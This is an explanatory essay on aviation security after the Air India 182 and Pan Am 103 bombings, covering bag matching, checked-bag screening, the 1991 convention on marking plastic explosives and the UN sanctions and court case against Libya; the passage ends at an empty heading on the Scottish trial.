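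On 22 June 1985 a man calling himself M. Singh checked in a suitcase at Vancouver for a Canadian Pacific flight to Toronto. He had a confirmed seat on that flight, but was only on the waiting list for the Air India flight from Toronto to Delhi. Airlines did not normally tag a bag through to another carrier's flight unless the passenger had a confirmed reservation on it. But he insisted, the airport was busy, and the agent tagged the suitcase through to Delhi. He did not board. According to *Lessons to be learned*, Bob Rae's 2005 review for the Canadian government, Canadian Pacific neither counted its passengers nor compared them with the bags.

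Canadian rules already barred any bag that the airline had not authorized. But if someone bought a ticket, checked a bag and walked away, the airline had probably authorized the bag, so the rule did not stop it.

Air India knew that Sikh separatists threatened it, and had stricter security than almost any other airline in Canada. Its security programme included removing the bags of passengers who failed to board. In Toronto it X-rayed checked luggage, but the machine broke down after two and a quarter hours, having scanned between half and three-quarters of the bags. Guards checked the rest with a hand-held vapour detector that a police dog handler and a local explosives specialist had judged ineffective that January. The guards opened no bags. Nobody knows whether the suitcase from Vancouver arrived before or after the breakdown.

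Early on 23 June the bomb destroyed Air India flight 182 off Ireland, killing all 329 people on board. A second suitcase from Vancouver, also without its passenger, had exploded at Tokyo's Narita airport less than an hour earlier and killed two baggage handlers before they could load it onto another Air India flight.

Canada did not open a full public inquiry until 2006. John Major, the retired Supreme Court judge who led it, reported in June 2010 and blamed a "cascading series of errors" by the government, the police and the intelligence service, as quoted by Outlook India. The report, published by Public Safety Canada, also records that no police dog handler was on duty at Toronto or at Montreal's Mirabel airport, where the flight stopped. Major said matching bags to passengers at each step would have prevented the bombing. That seems right, because the plan depended on the suitcase travelling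 alone and did not require anyone to defeat the X-ray machine.

Canada had reached much the same conclusion soon after the attack. Blair Seaborn, a senior official, recommended in a review that international flights carry checked bags only if the passenger was also on board. Canada became the first ICAO member to require this, and later extended the rule to domestic flights. ICAO then added bag matching to Annex 17. Rae dates that standard to December 1987, while IATA's *Hold Baggage (HB) Security Procedures* (2024), guidance from the airlines' trade association, dates it to 1986. The ICAO Council may have adopted the standard in 1986 and required states to apply it from December 1987.

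### How bag matching works

At check-in, staff record each bag's tag number under its owner's name, and at the gate they record who boards. If a passenger has checked a bag but not boarded, loaders look up the tag number, find the bag and take it off. Airlines can do this with numbered stickers and a paper list, but most now link the boarding computer to a baggage system that compares the records automatically.

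The airline must match bags to passengers again wherever either changes aircraft. At a stopover, it must also check that every continuing passenger who got off has reboarded. If M. Singh had flown from Vancouver to Toronto and then gone home, a match at Vancouver alone would not have shown that his bag was travelling on without him.

Matching bags to passengers does not require detecting explosives. It stops a bomber who wants to survive, but not a suicide bomber, who boards with the bag or carries the bomb into the cabin. Rae mentions two Russian airliners that exploded almost simultaneously in August 2004, probably because of suicide bombers. Matching also fails if someone has tricked a passenger into carrying a bomb, because the passenger boards in good faith and the records agree. It also misses a bomb that someone slips into a matched bag after check-in.

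Machine screening examines a bag's contents instead, so in principle it also works against suicide bombers and duped passengers. But it depends on equipment that can find a small amount of explosive among ordinary belongings, and on staff who respond correctly to an alarm. In the 1980s no airport had such equipment for routine use.

### Pan Am 103 and the rule that Pan Am did not follow

On 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland, killing all 259 people on board and 11 on the ground. According to the prosecution and the law firm Kreindler's *The Bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 Over Lockerbie*, Libyan agents put the suitcase containing the bomb on an Air Malta flight from Malta to Frankfurt, with a tag for onward transfer. On this account, Pan Am then took the suitcase to London and loaded it onto the aircraft for New York, although it belonged to no passenger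 on any of these flights.

When Pan Am 103 was bombed, US regulations already required any bag flying without its passenger to be physically searched. But months earlier, Pan Am had stopped matching or searching interline bags (those transferred from other airlines) and only X-rayed them. According to the President's Commission on Aviation Security and Terrorism (1990), airport X-ray machines could not reliably detect the plastic explosive in the bomb. Pan Am's records suggested that one interline bag on the flight belonged to nobody on board.

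Pan Am officials told the Commission that the FAA's director of aviation security had verbally approved the X-ray method, which he denied. But the FAA's conduct suggests that it tolerated the practice. One of its inspectors visited Pan Am's Frankfurt operation in October 1988 and was troubled that it had no system for tracking interline bags. He wrote that security there was held together by hard work and "the tenuous threads of luck", yet he concluded that Pan Am was meeting the minimum requirements. An FAA bulletin issued before the bombing had told American airlines to apply matching rigorously.

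After the bombing, the FAA proposed fines of $630,000 against Pan Am for various violations. It did not cite the airline for replacing bag matching with X-rays, and its official report did not mention the unexplained bag. In May 1989 FAA inspectors found that major violations continued at Frankfurt, where they rated the four other American airlines "good". One inspector wrote that everyone flying out of Frankfurt on Pan Am was "at great risk". The problems lasted until September, nine months after the bombing, when the head of the FAA met Pan Am's chief executive. The airline then corrected them within a week.

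The President's Commission called the FAA a reactive agency and said that the Pan Am 103 bombing "may well have been preventable". It chose cautious wording because investigators had not yet established by May 1990 how the bomb got on board. One possibility was that someone put it in a container of bags at Heathrow that staff had left open and unattended for half an hour. Leaving the container unattended broke no FAA rule at the time.

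In 1992, a civil jury in New York found that Pan Am and its security company had committed wilful misconduct that was a substantial factor in the Lockerbie disaster, according to the appeal ruling *Air Disaster at Lockerbie Scotland on Dec. 21, 1988, In re*. Kreindler puts the total paid in more than 250 cases by 1996 at over $500 million. An airline that saved money by not searching bags could therefore lose far more in court, although Pan Am had gone out of business by then.

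The families of the Pan Am 103 victims helped keep the government's attention. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, reported in *Technology Against Terrorism* (1991) that public anger after earlier attacks had usually faded within days or weeks. This time two family groups kept demanding radical improvements in airline security, and the Commission was set up because the families had sought an inquiry. The Air India families had no such success. They told Rae that Canadians had never accepted the bombing as a national tragedy, and he agreed that the country had not fully understood it.

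The FAA then tightened matching, but only on international flights. According to the government's later list of its responses, *Recommendations of the President's Commission on Aviation Security and Terrorism*, it wrote the ICAO standard into the airlines' security programme from December 1990. (The same list gives December 1991 elsewhere.)

### Early detectors and the law of 1990

The FAA was already funding research on machines to detect plastic explosives before the Pan Am bombing. Under a 1985 contract, it bought six thermal neutron analysis (TNA) machines, which bombard a bag with slow neutrons and measure the radiation that nitrogen gives off. Explosives usually contain a lot of nitrogen, but so do wool and leather. If operators make the machine sensitive enough to find a small bomb, it also raises more false alarms, and staff have to search the bag each time.

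The Commission watched a TNA machine at work at Kennedy airport in New York. It concluded that in normal use the machine could reliably detect only amounts of explosive far larger than terrorists used. The Pan Am bomb probably weighed no more than half the smallest amount the machine could reliably detect. The FAA nevertheless planned to make American airlines buy 150 of the machines for 40 international airports. Only one company made them, and the estimated cost was $175 million, or nearly $1.2 million each.

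The Commission recommended waiting for something better than TNA. The *Aviation Security Improvement Act*, which became law on 16 November 1990, cited the Commission's finding that existing systems could not protect passengers adequately. Section 108 followed the Commission's advice on TNA, and the FAA deferred use of the machines. In September 1993 the FAA published a performance standard open to any technology, but TNA could not meet it. The first machine to pass, in December 1994, used computed tomography. Like a hospital CT scanner, it built up a picture of the bag in slices.

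This delay was reasonable, because 150 machines that would miss a bomb like the one on Pan Am 103 would have been expensive and might have given airlines an excuse to relax bag matching, as X-ray machines had given Pan Am. But domestic bag matching needed no new detector, so the FAA did not have the same reason to delay it. Mary Schiavo, the Transportation Department's inspector general from 1990 to 1996, says that her office repeatedly recommended it. "The FAA simply didn't want to hear about it," she told Yeoman (2002) in *Airline Insecurity*. The agency answered that the country had never had a major terrorist attack on domestic aviation.

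### The 1997 trial of bag matching

Airlines said that matching every bag to a passenger would cripple domestic flights, which had tight connections and short turnarounds. When TWA flight 800 exploded off New York in July 1996, many people at first suspected a bomb, but investigators later blamed the fuel tank. Official estimates from that year, reproduced by the Cato Institute, put start-up costs and lost revenue from full matching at $2 billion, and the cost of 3,000 screening machines at $1.9 billion.

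The FAA commissioned an experiment in which eleven airlines matched bags to passengers for two weeks in May 1997, on about 8,000 domestic flights carrying nearly 750,000 people. Barnett, Shumsky and colleagues helped to design the trial and analysed the results in *Safe At Home* (2001). The trial covered about 4 per cent of domestic routes, chosen to include shuttles, transcontinental flights and both busy and quiet routes through hubs, according to INFORMS's *Little Disruption to US Aviation if International Anti-Terrorist Measure Is Adopted* (2001). The researchers also calculated how much one late departure would delay later flights.

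They estimated these effects for the whole domestic system:

| | Matching every passenger | Matching the 5% whom a security profile selects |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay per flight | about 1 minute | about 15 seconds |
| Cost to airlines per boarding passenger | about 40 cents | about 20 cents |

Full matching would delay about one flight in seven, by seven minutes on average. Airlines would need to cancel almost no flights and would lose fewer bags.

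The cost of matching passengers to their bags does not fall in proportion to the number of passengers matched. *Positive Passenger Baggage Match*, a preliminary note by Barnett (1997), assumed that an airline needs the same boarding-pass readers and software whether it matches 5 per cent of passengers or all of them. Removing bags was a smaller problem than airlines had suggested. Barnett estimated that staff would try to pull a bag from about 4.5 per cent of flights if all passengers were matched, and from only about one flight in 450 if 5 per cent were selected.

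Scaling up the trial's passenger numbers gives roughly 490 million domestic boardings a year, so full matching would have cost airlines about $200 million annually. The $2 billion estimate isn't directly comparable because it included start-up costs and lost revenue, but the lower figure suggests that the industry had exaggerated the disruption. However, the trial lasted only two weeks, and Barnett and colleagues warn against treating it as proof of how the whole system would run permanently.

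The trial could not measure how many bombings would be prevented by matching bags to passengers. Barnett compared matching to the tamper-proof seals on groceries, which cost billions although nobody knows how many poisonings they have stopped. The United States continued to match bags for 5 per cent of passengers on domestic flights. Matching bags for every passenger would have added about 20 cents per passenger and 45 seconds per flight.

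### Screening every bag

In May 2001 Barnett thought that screening all American checked luggage by machine was many years and perhaps decades away. Six months later Congress set a deadline of 31 December 2002. The September 11 attacks had changed what Congress was willing to pay for, even though the hijackers had not put bombs in the hold. Under the new law a federal agency, the Transportation Security Administration, took over screening from the airlines. Critics said that inspecting baggage could cost as much as $12 billion. Congress later gave some airports another year to meet the deadline.

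ICAO required states to screen all checked bags at the airport of origin from 1 January 2006. IATA traces the requirement to the eleventh amendment of Annex 17. In 2005 Canada, where the Air India suitcase had been checked in, was still screening checked bags systematically only on flights to the United States. It planned to meet the ICAO deadline on the last possible day.

IATA now regards the rule that a bag must fly with its owner as "outdated and futile", because machines screen every bag. Annex 17 already lets an airline carry an unaccompanied bag if it has identified it as unaccompanied and screened it appropriately. Airlines save time and money by leaving a missing passenger's bag on board, so IATA has an interest in this argument. In its own guidance, IATA still tells airlines to remove the luggage of a passenger who gets off at a stop where everyone must stay on board.

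The requirement to screen every bag took effect twenty and a half years after Air India 182 and seventeen years after Pan Am 103. ICAO had required bag matching within about two and a half years of the Air India bombing. Screening took longer partly because no machine met the FAA's standard until December 1994, while airlines could match bags using lists and stickers.

Airlines and the FAA, rather than technology, account for the next seven years of delay. European countries began to match bags and introduce detectors soon after Lockerbie, while American airlines fought matching and were slow to use the machines, according to *It's up to government to put safety over profit*, a Los Angeles Times commentary written 13 years after the bombing. Airlines had to pay for security that mainly protected them against a rare event, and the FAA treated the absence of a domestic bombing as a reason not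 to insist on it. Once the federal government took over the job, Congress gave it about 13 months. The remaining three years before ICAO's deadline probably reflect the time and money that other countries needed to buy machines and rebuild baggage halls around them.

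## The 1991 convention on marking plastic explosives

After the Pan Am 103 bombing, the FAA paid for research on better detectors, while Britain and Czechoslovakia proposed changing plastic explosives to make them easier to detect. On 1 March 1991, 41 states signed a convention under which manufacturers must add a detection agent to the plastic explosives they make, with a few exceptions.

### How a detection agent works

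A vapour detector draws in air and tests it for particular molecules, so it can find only bombs that give off vapour. RDX and PETN, the main ingredients of plastic explosives, give off very little. The National Research Council's *Containing the Threat from Illegal Bombings* (1998), a report by scientific advisers to the US government, gives this as the reason vapour detectors had difficulty finding them.

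The convention's Technical Annex puts a number on the problem. As printed in ICAO's *Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives for the Purpose of Detection* (1991), it covers explosives that meet all of these conditions:

- The high explosive in them, when pure, has a vapour pressure below 10⁻⁴ pascals at 25°C.
- They contain a binder.
- They are malleable or flexible at normal room temperature.

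Normal air pressure is about 100,000 pascals, so even if the vapour had built up in a sealed room as far as it could, at most about one molecule in a billion in the air would be the explosive.

A detection agent evaporates much more readily than RDX. The manufacturer mixes it evenly through the explosive, some escapes into the air, and the detector only has to recognize the agent. A machine that misses RDX can therefore find a marked explosive made from it. In a Foreign and Commonwealth Office (1991) file, a British official advised that existing technology would be good enough and that a hand-held detector would cost a few thousand pounds. The TNA machines that the FAA had wanted airlines to buy cost nearly $1.2 million each, although they were meant to find unmarked explosives too.

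The annex sets a minimum concentration for each agent, measured when the explosive is made:

| Detection agent | Minimum by mass | Change since 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethylene glycol dinitrate (EGDN) | 0.2% | None |
| 2,3-Dimethyl-2,3-dinitrobutane (DMNB) | 1.0% | Raised from 0.1% on 19 December 2005 |
| para-Mononitrotoluene (p-MNT) | 0.5% | None |
| ortho-Mononitrotoluene (o-MNT) | No longer on the list | Deleted on 27 March 2002 |

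Producers can use any of the three listed agents, so an airport that relies on marking needs equipment that detects all of them. The United States chose DMNB. An explosive counts as marked if its normal recipe already includes enough of a listed agent.

### Semtex and the British-Czechoslovak proposal

Investigators identified the explosive on Pan Am 103 as Semtex, made at a state factory near Pardubice in Czechoslovakia. Piera Valdés, an aviation lawyer whom ICAO's Legal Committee asked to review the convention, writes in *Preliminary Report of the Rapporteur of the Legal Committee* (2025) that British police found about 48 kilograms of Semtex in a London flat on the day of the bombing, some of it already divided into charges. Irish security forces had also found significant amounts.

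Czechoslovakia, which had exported Semtex for years, now offered to help control it. Talks with British officials began in Prague on 6 January 1989. Four days later the Czechoslovak foreign minister, Jaromír Johanes, met William Waldegrave, a British Foreign Office minister, in Paris. Johanes proposed a joint initiative at the United Nations for a convention on plastic explosives, according to a parliamentary answer in Hansard (1989). By April Czechoslovakia had said it was willing to mark Semtex, according to an earlier answer by Waldegrave in Hansard (1989).

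A letter in the files of Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs (1989) helps explain the offer. The Irish ambassador visited Prague that February and found Czechoslovak officials worried about their country's image because the press had linked it indirectly to Lockerbie. They told him that Czechoslovakia had stopped exporting Semtex years earlier and made only enough for its own needs, mainly mining and quarrying. If so, marking would lose it few sales. But officials disagreed about when exports had ended. One at the foreign trade department said 1976, while Johanes had said 1982, the date the government later gave publicly. The trade official also could not say whether Czechoslovakia had ever made foreign buyers certify who would use the explosive.

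Czechoslovakia planned to take its proposal to the legal committee of the UN General Assembly, but Britain wanted ICAO to handle the matter because it was technical and could stall indefinitely at the UN. The ambassador thought the Czechoslovak government also wished to avoid an air transport setting, which would remind people of Lockerbie. Besides marking, the Czechoslovak plan would have required producer states to report the amounts and importing countries of their exports each year to a public UN register.

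ICAO drafted the treaty, and the UN gave it political support. The final text left out the proposed export register. The convention requires states to report the measures they have taken, but not what they sell or to whom.

In early 1989, ICAO's Council first urged work on marking. Piera Valdés dates its resolution to 31 January, but Interpol's *Firearms and Explosives* (1990) gives 16 February. The later date fits better with the Irish letter, which mentions a recent ICAO meeting that Britain's transport secretary had attended. A new group of specialists met from 6 to 10 March and concluded that manufacturers could mark plastic explosives with an additive. In another answer in Hansard, Waldegrave later told Parliament that further technical study was needed before any negotiation.

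On 14 June the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Security Council resolution 635 (1989)*, recording its concern at "the ease with which plastic or sheet explosives can be used" by terrorists without detection. The Council urged all states, and producers in particular, to research ways of making these explosives easier to detect and to share the results, according to the news summary *Easier detection of plastic explosives urged by Security Council*. It also urged ICAO to intensify its work on a system for marking them, but did not itself require any marking. The next day Britain, which had sponsored the resolution, and Czechoslovakia sent the UN Secretary-General a joint letter asking for support. In the letter, which the United Nations published, the two governments pointed out that such explosives also threatened other transport, government buildings and businesses.

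Two weeks later the ICAO Council made the treaty the top priority of its Legal Committee. In September a bomb containing similar explosive destroyed UTA flight 772 over the Sahara. That autumn the ICAO Assembly unanimously endorsed the project after a joint British and Czechoslovak proposal, and the UN General Assembly supported it in Resolution 44/29 on 4 December. By then the communist government in Prague was collapsing, but a British minister told Parliament that this had not affected the initiative (Hansard).

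In 1990 ICAO convened a legal sub-committee, the full Legal Committee, a joint session of lawyers and explosives specialists, and another meeting of the specialists, a schedule Piera Valdés considers unprecedented. The final conference opened in Montreal on 12 February 1991 with a speech by Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, the only UN Secretary-General to attend an ICAO treaty conference. Delegates adopted the convention by consensus.

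The Montreal Convention of 1971 was completed faster than the marking convention, although Piera Valdés also calls the marking convention ICAO's fastest treaty. The Montreal Convention took 15 months from the ICAO Assembly's request to signature, while the marking convention took about 17. States signed the marking convention 26 months after Lockerbie. Its drafters still did well, since they had no earlier treaty to copy and had to agree on the chemistry as well as the law.

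### Why the convention covers only plastic explosives

Several delegations wanted a broader treaty. Some proposed including other explosives, and some wanted additives that would identify the manufacturer. IATA, the airlines' association, accepted plastic explosives as a starting point but asked the conference to allow for adding others later.

The Soviet Union, the United States, Cuba, France, China, Japan and others objected to extending the treaty beyond plastic and sheet explosives. They argued that the specialists had tested only those types and that a wider treaty would risk the progress already made. They also argued that a narrow treaty would win ratifications sooner, and that states could add a protocol if science later allowed it. Piera Valdés cites John Augustin's 1992 writing on the convention for the view that delegates valued early entry into force above greater long-term effectiveness.

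The conference also asked the ICAO Council to give high priority to studying the marking of other explosives. In 2001, days after the September 11 attacks, the ICAO Assembly was still asking the Council to complete such studies, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives for the Purpose of Detection* (2010). The convention still covers only plastic explosives.

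The drafters also left out criminal law. The first rapporteur, A. W. G. Kean, had suggested new international offences with duties to prosecute and extradite, modelled on the hijacking treaties. Both the sub-committee and the Legal Committee rejected this. Delegates did not think possessing unmarked explosive was grave enough to be an international crime, and the 1971 convention already covered anyone who put a bomb on an aircraft. Leaving out new offences also avoided reopening the old arguments over extradition and political motives.

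### What a state must do

A party must prohibit and prevent the manufacture of unmarked plastic explosive on its territory, including by reprocessing old material. It must also stop unmarked explosive from entering or leaving the country. Its military and police may still move their old unmarked stock across borders for purposes consistent with the convention, such as a joint exercise with another country.

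Other duties depend on when someone made the explosive and who holds it:

| Unmarked plastic explosive | What the state must ensure | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian stock from before the convention bound the state | Holders destroy it, use it up lawfully, mark it or make it permanently ineffective | 3 years |
| Military and police stock from before then, not built into weapons | The same | 15 years |
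| Explosive already built into authorized military devices | It may remain there | None |
| Limited quantities for research, detection training, equipment tests or forensic science | Strict control over who holds it | None |
| Explosive made later, outside the exemptions | Destruction | As soon as possible |

The exemption for military devices covers shells, missiles, mines and grenades, among other things. For three years after joining, a producer state may also put newly made unmarked explosive into such weapons. After that, new plastic explosive must contain a detection agent even if it is made for the armed forces, though they have a long period to use up their old unmarked stock.

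The time limits run separately for each state. For the first parties, the civilian limit expired in June 2001 and the military one in June 2013. Russia, which joined in 2007, had until November 2022 for its military stock. Sierra Leone, the most recent state to join, has until December 2034.

The convention creates no offences itself, so each government has to pass laws to enforce it. According to the Australian Department of Home Affairs, Australia's criminal code made it an offence to make, possess, traffic in, import or export unmarked plastic explosive without a minister's authorization from 25 August 2007, the day the convention took effect there. A small state that buys its explosives abroad can depend largely on other governments' controls. Andorra declared on joining that it lacked the facilities to control imports effectively, and undertook to buy only from parties to the convention,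 so that the exporting or transit country would already have checked the material.

### The expert commission and the amendment procedure

The convention set up an International Explosives Technical Commission of 15 to 19 specialists to help keep the annex up to date. The parties nominate them and the ICAO Council appoints them for three years. They assess developments in making, marking and detecting explosives, and can recommend changes to the annex by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote.

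A change then goes through these steps:

1. The Council notifies the parties of the proposal, and they have 90 days to comment.
2. The commission considers the comments and reports back, and the Council decides whether to propose the change for adoption.
3. The parties have another 90 days to object in writing. If fewer than five do so, the change is adopted.
4. It normally takes effect 180 days later for every party that did not object.

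If five or more states object, the proposal goes back to the commission, and the Council may call a conference of all parties. A state that says nothing is bound by an adopted change, whereas an ordinary treaty amendment requires each state to ratify it. When Colombia joined in 2013, it partly opted out by declaring that changes would bind it only after its own constitutional review.

The procedure worked for the two amendments on record. On 27 September 2001, the parties adopted an amendment deleting o-MNT, which took effect six months later. The tenfold increase in DMNB followed in 2005.

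The procedure for amending the annex cannot change the main articles, and Article I limits the treaty to plastic explosives. The conference considered adding a procedure for amending the main articles. Mali argued that states should not rule out a future need for one. Japan proposed that two-thirds of the parties at a conference could approve an amendment, which would enter into force once two-thirds of all parties, including at least five producer states, had ratified it. Germany and the United States strongly opposed the Japanese text. Argentina also wanted no such clause and did not expect the articles ever to need amending. Other delegations feared confusion with the procedure for the annex, or thought the general law of treaties was sufficient. The final convention has no amendment clause for its main articles, so widening its scope would require ICAO's full treaty-making process.

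The International Explosives Technical Commission has lost most of its work. It first met in December 1999 and held its eighth session in November 2010. ICAO's Council decided in 2011 to call meetings only when necessary, and the commission did not meet again until May 2021, according to ICAO's *Review of the Role of the International Explosives Technical Commission* (2024). A working group on innovation in aviation security now gives ICAO most of its technical advice on detection. In March 2024 the Council concluded that the commission had fulfilled its original mandate. It asked the Legal Committee to consider whether to abolish the commission or redefine its role, and the committee added the question to its programme that June.

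### Producer states and the slow entry into force

To enter into force, the convention needed 35 ratifications, at least five of them from states that make plastic explosives. Otherwise, it could have taken effect among non-producers alone while factories elsewhere continued to make unmarked explosives. Each state must declare whether it is a producer when it joins.

The convention entered into force on 21 June 1998, more than seven years after signature, whereas the Hague Convention had taken ten months. The requirement for 35 ratifications was more of an obstacle than the condition on producers, which had been met by April 1995, when Norway, Spain, Switzerland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia had all joined as declared producers. Ghana supplied the last ratification needed in April 1998, according to the dates in Verdragenbank's *Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives for the Purpose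 of Detection*. Even if the treaty had needed only ten ratifications, like the Hague Convention, it would not have had enough until December 1994.

Two-thirds of the first 35 parties made no plastic explosive and probably saw little urgency. The main sponsors were also slow. Britain ratified in April 1997, the same month as the United States, which had first needed Congress to pass a law. The 1991 conference had called on producers to start marking without waiting, so we cannot tell from the date of entry into force when each factory began.

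The convention now has 156 parties, and none has joined since Sierra Leone in October 2019. Twenty-five parties have declared themselves producers, including the United States, Russia, India, Brazil, France, Germany, Britain and the Czech Republic.

States declare whether they produce plastic explosives only when they join the convention, so no official list exists of producers outside it. China, Israel, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea are not parties. Israel and Pakistan signed on the first day but never ratified. China took part in the negotiations, did not sign, and now applies the convention only in Hong Kong, where Britain had brought it into effect. All five have arms industries, and at least some of them very probably make plastic explosives.

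### What marking has achieved

In 1998 the National Research Council wrote that any marking scheme is flawed if bombers can get unmarked explosives that screeners cannot detect. It mentioned old commercial and military stocks, explosives from a state that sponsors terrorism, and home-made explosives. According to Piera Valdés, bombers have since moved towards improvised devices, some made from chemicals with ordinary uses, which the convention does not cover.

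Parties promised to eliminate much of their old unmarked explosive, but nobody checks whether they have. ICAO has no power to verify its destruction or inspect factories. By contrast, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sends inspectors to the sites its treaty covers. Piera Valdés thinks the 15 years allowed to the military may have been too long. A duty that depends on a government's own reports is also unlikely to stop a government willing to supply terrorists.

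There is also little information on whether parties have passed the laws they need. In 2000, ICAO counted 50 states, about a quarter of its members, with legislation on its aviation security treaties. Piera Valdés infers that implementation is still limited, including for the marking convention, but the evidence is thin because the count is old and covered the treaties generally. A missing law also matters much less in a country without a plastic explosives factory than in one of the 25 declared producer countries.

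In 2021 the commission surveyed the parties on their compliance and on how well current equipment detects unmarked explosives. The replies were too poor to support any conclusions. The commission's members then favoured an independent study, but the Council decided in 2024 not to pursue one, citing limited resources and more pressing priorities.

Detectors have also improved, so airports depend less on the agents. By 1998 the National Research Council considered direct detection of unmarked explosives clearly preferable, though somewhat harder, and recommended that the United States concentrate its spending on it. The council advised against extending marking beyond what the convention required for the time being, partly because of the cost of treating bulk explosives. The commission acknowledged in 2022 that airport detection methods rely only partly on the agents.

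There seems to be no published count of attacks that marking has prevented, and ICAO's 2024 review does not mention any bomb that a marking agent helped to find. A count of discoveries would also miss attacks that were abandoned because the bombers could not get unmarked explosive. A fall in bombings with plastic explosives would not prove that marking worked, because airports introduced bag matching and better screening machines over the same period.

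There are still reasonable arguments for the convention. If governments enforce the ban, it stops factories in countries that are parties from adding to the supply of unmarked explosive, and there are few enough factories to make enforcement practical. The National Research Council expected that bombers who wanted to avoid detection would have to look for unmarked supplies, and noted that dealing with black markets or foreign producers carries a substantial risk of exposure. Marking also lets cheap equipment detect explosives that only expensive machines could otherwise find. This matters most outside large airports, and the commission noted that police and forensic services may depend partly or entirely on the marking agents.

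Piera Valdés credits the convention with substantially reducing unmarked stocks. This is plausible for commercial stocks, which states had to eliminate within three years, but he gives no figures, and his criticism of ICAO's lack of oversight suggests that nobody has reliable ones.

He also thinks it unfair to judge the drafters by present threats. They faced a specific danger, governments wanted quick results, and searching for a complete solution could have delayed a useful one. This is a persuasive defence of the narrow scope, since the specialists had tested only plastic and sheet explosives. It is a less convincing defence of the missing amendment clause. Delegates could have left a way to add explosives without predicting which ones terrorists would turn to next, and Japan had given them a draft.

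## Libya and the Lockerbie case from sanctions to the open prosecution

UN sanctions over the bombing of Pan Am 103 required identifying a culprit, whereas delegates could agree to mark plastic explosives once they knew what kind of explosive had destroyed the plane. States signed the marking convention 26 months after the bombing. Eight months later, on 14 November 1991, Scottish and American prosecutors charged two Libyans, Abdelbaset al-Megrahi and Al Amin Khalifa Fhimah. UN sanctions on Libya began in April 1992, 40 months after the bombing.

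The treaty was probably easier to negotiate because no culprit had been named. China voted for the 1989 Security Council resolution that urged work on marking explosives, although it never joined the treaty. It abstained on the sanctions against Libya in 1992 and 1993.

### How investigators came to accuse Libya

Investigators first suspected the PFLP-General Command, a Syrian-backed group that had split from the PFLP. When West German police arrested some of its members in October 1988, they found a bomb inside a Toshiba radio-cassette player. The Lockerbie bomb was also in a Toshiba. Iran had a possible motive, because an American warship had shot down an Iranian airliner that July, killing 290 people.

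Two finds in the debris shifted suspicion to Libya. Scorched clothing from the suitcase led detectives in September 1989 to a shop in Sliema, Malta. The shopkeeper, Tony Gauci, remembered a Libyan who had bought an odd assortment of clothes without regard to size. Searchers had also recovered a piece of shirt with a tiny fragment of circuit board embedded in it. In June 1990 an FBI examiner matched the fragment to the MST-13, a timer from the Zurich firm Mebo, which had supplied about twenty of them to Libya. Megrahi, whom prosecutors described as an intelligence officer, had dealings with Mebo and had visited Malta in December 1988, the month of the bombing.

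The timer match came about seven weeks before Iraq invaded Kuwait. This counts against the view of some critics that the United States turned its attention to Libya because it wanted Syria's help against Iraq.

### Resolutions 731, 748 and 883

In late November 1991 Britain and the United States demanded that Libya surrender the two men for trial, accept responsibility for its officials, disclose everything it knew and pay compensation. France wanted Libya's cooperation over the bombing of UTA flight 772. The Security Council supported the three governments in successive resolutions:

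| Resolution | Vote | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 731, 21 January 1992 | Unanimous | Urged Libya to respond fully to the requests, with no penalty |
| 748, 31 March 1992 | 10 for, 5 abstentions | Banned flights to and from Libya and sales of aircraft, aircraft parts and arms; told states to cut Libyan diplomatic staff |
| 883, 11 November 1993 | 11 for, 4 abstentions | Froze Libyan state funds abroad, with large exemptions, and banned the sale of some oil equipment |

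The UN's *Security Council resolution 748 (1992)* passed with only one vote more than the minimum. It required every state to refuse take-off, landing or overflight to any aircraft flying to or from Libya, unless a Council committee approved the flight for humanitarian reasons. It also required Libya to renounce terrorism "by concrete actions". The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind all members. Duties under the Charter override air service agreements, so the resolution avoided the legal objection made to the G7's Bonn Declaration.

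The financial sanctions in UN Security Council resolution 883 (1993) were weaker than they looked because they exempted money from sales of petroleum and agricultural products. Oil earned Libya nearly all its export income, and European countries that bought it did not want to stop.

Libya also tested the flight ban on 16 April 1996, when a Libyan aircraft flew from Tripoli to Jeddah during the pilgrimage season, although the Council had already arranged for Libyan pilgrims to travel lawfully. According to vLex's *Security Council says flight of Libyan aircraft to Jeddah a clear violation* (1996), the Council called the flight "totally unacceptable" and said it would review the matter if further violations occurred.

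### Libya's case at the International Court of Justice

Libya answered the charges by opening its own investigation, and asked Britain and the United States for their evidence. They refused. On 3 March 1992 it sued both at the International Court of Justice under the Montreal Convention of 1971. Its argument had four steps:

1. Bombing an aircraft is an offence under the convention, and Libya had jurisdiction because the suspects were on its territory.
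2. Article 7 let Libya either extradite them or submit the case to its own prosecutors.
3. Article 8 made extradition subject to Libyan law, which barred the extradition of Libyans.
4. Article 11 required Britain and the United States to assist a Libyan prosecution, so they could not withhold evidence and threaten Libya instead.

Libya had a strong case on the text of the Montreal Convention alone. Britain and the United States replied that the real dispute was about state terrorism, which the Security Council was already handling. They also had the obvious practical objection that Libya was proposing to try its own alleged agents for carrying out its own alleged orders. The annexes that Britain filed in June 1995, published as the International Court of Justice's *Volume I, Basic Documents* (1995), begin with the Montreal Convention, followed by the Council's resolutions.

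Libya asked for an interim order to stop the two governments from coercing it. The hearings ended on 28 March 1992, and three days later the Council adopted Resolution 748. On 14 April, the day before the sanctions began, the Court refused the order by 11 votes to 5. It reasoned that all UN members must carry out the Council's decisions, and that under Article 103 of the Charter this duty prevails over duties in any other treaty. The Court provisionally treated Resolution 748 as covered by this rule, but did not rule definitively on its legal effect.

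Mohammed Bedjaoui, one of the dissenting judges, thought that Libya's alleged responsibility for terrorism was a political matter for the Council, but that the extradition of two named men was a legal dispute the Court could decide. But the Council had included handing over the men in its demands, so the Court could hardly protect Libya's position on extradition without obstructing the Council's action on terrorism.

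In February 1998 the Court decided that it could hear the full case. Libya had sued before the Council adopted the two binding resolutions, so they could not retroactively remove its right to sue, and Resolution 731 was only a recommendation. The Court said it would consider at the full hearing whether the later resolutions had made Libya's claim pointless. The parties withdrew the cases in September 2003, before that hearing took place, so the Court never finally decided whether the Council could take away the choice that the Montreal Convention gave Libya. In practice the Council had done so, and the sanctions stayed in force for seven years.

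### The Scottish court in the Netherlands

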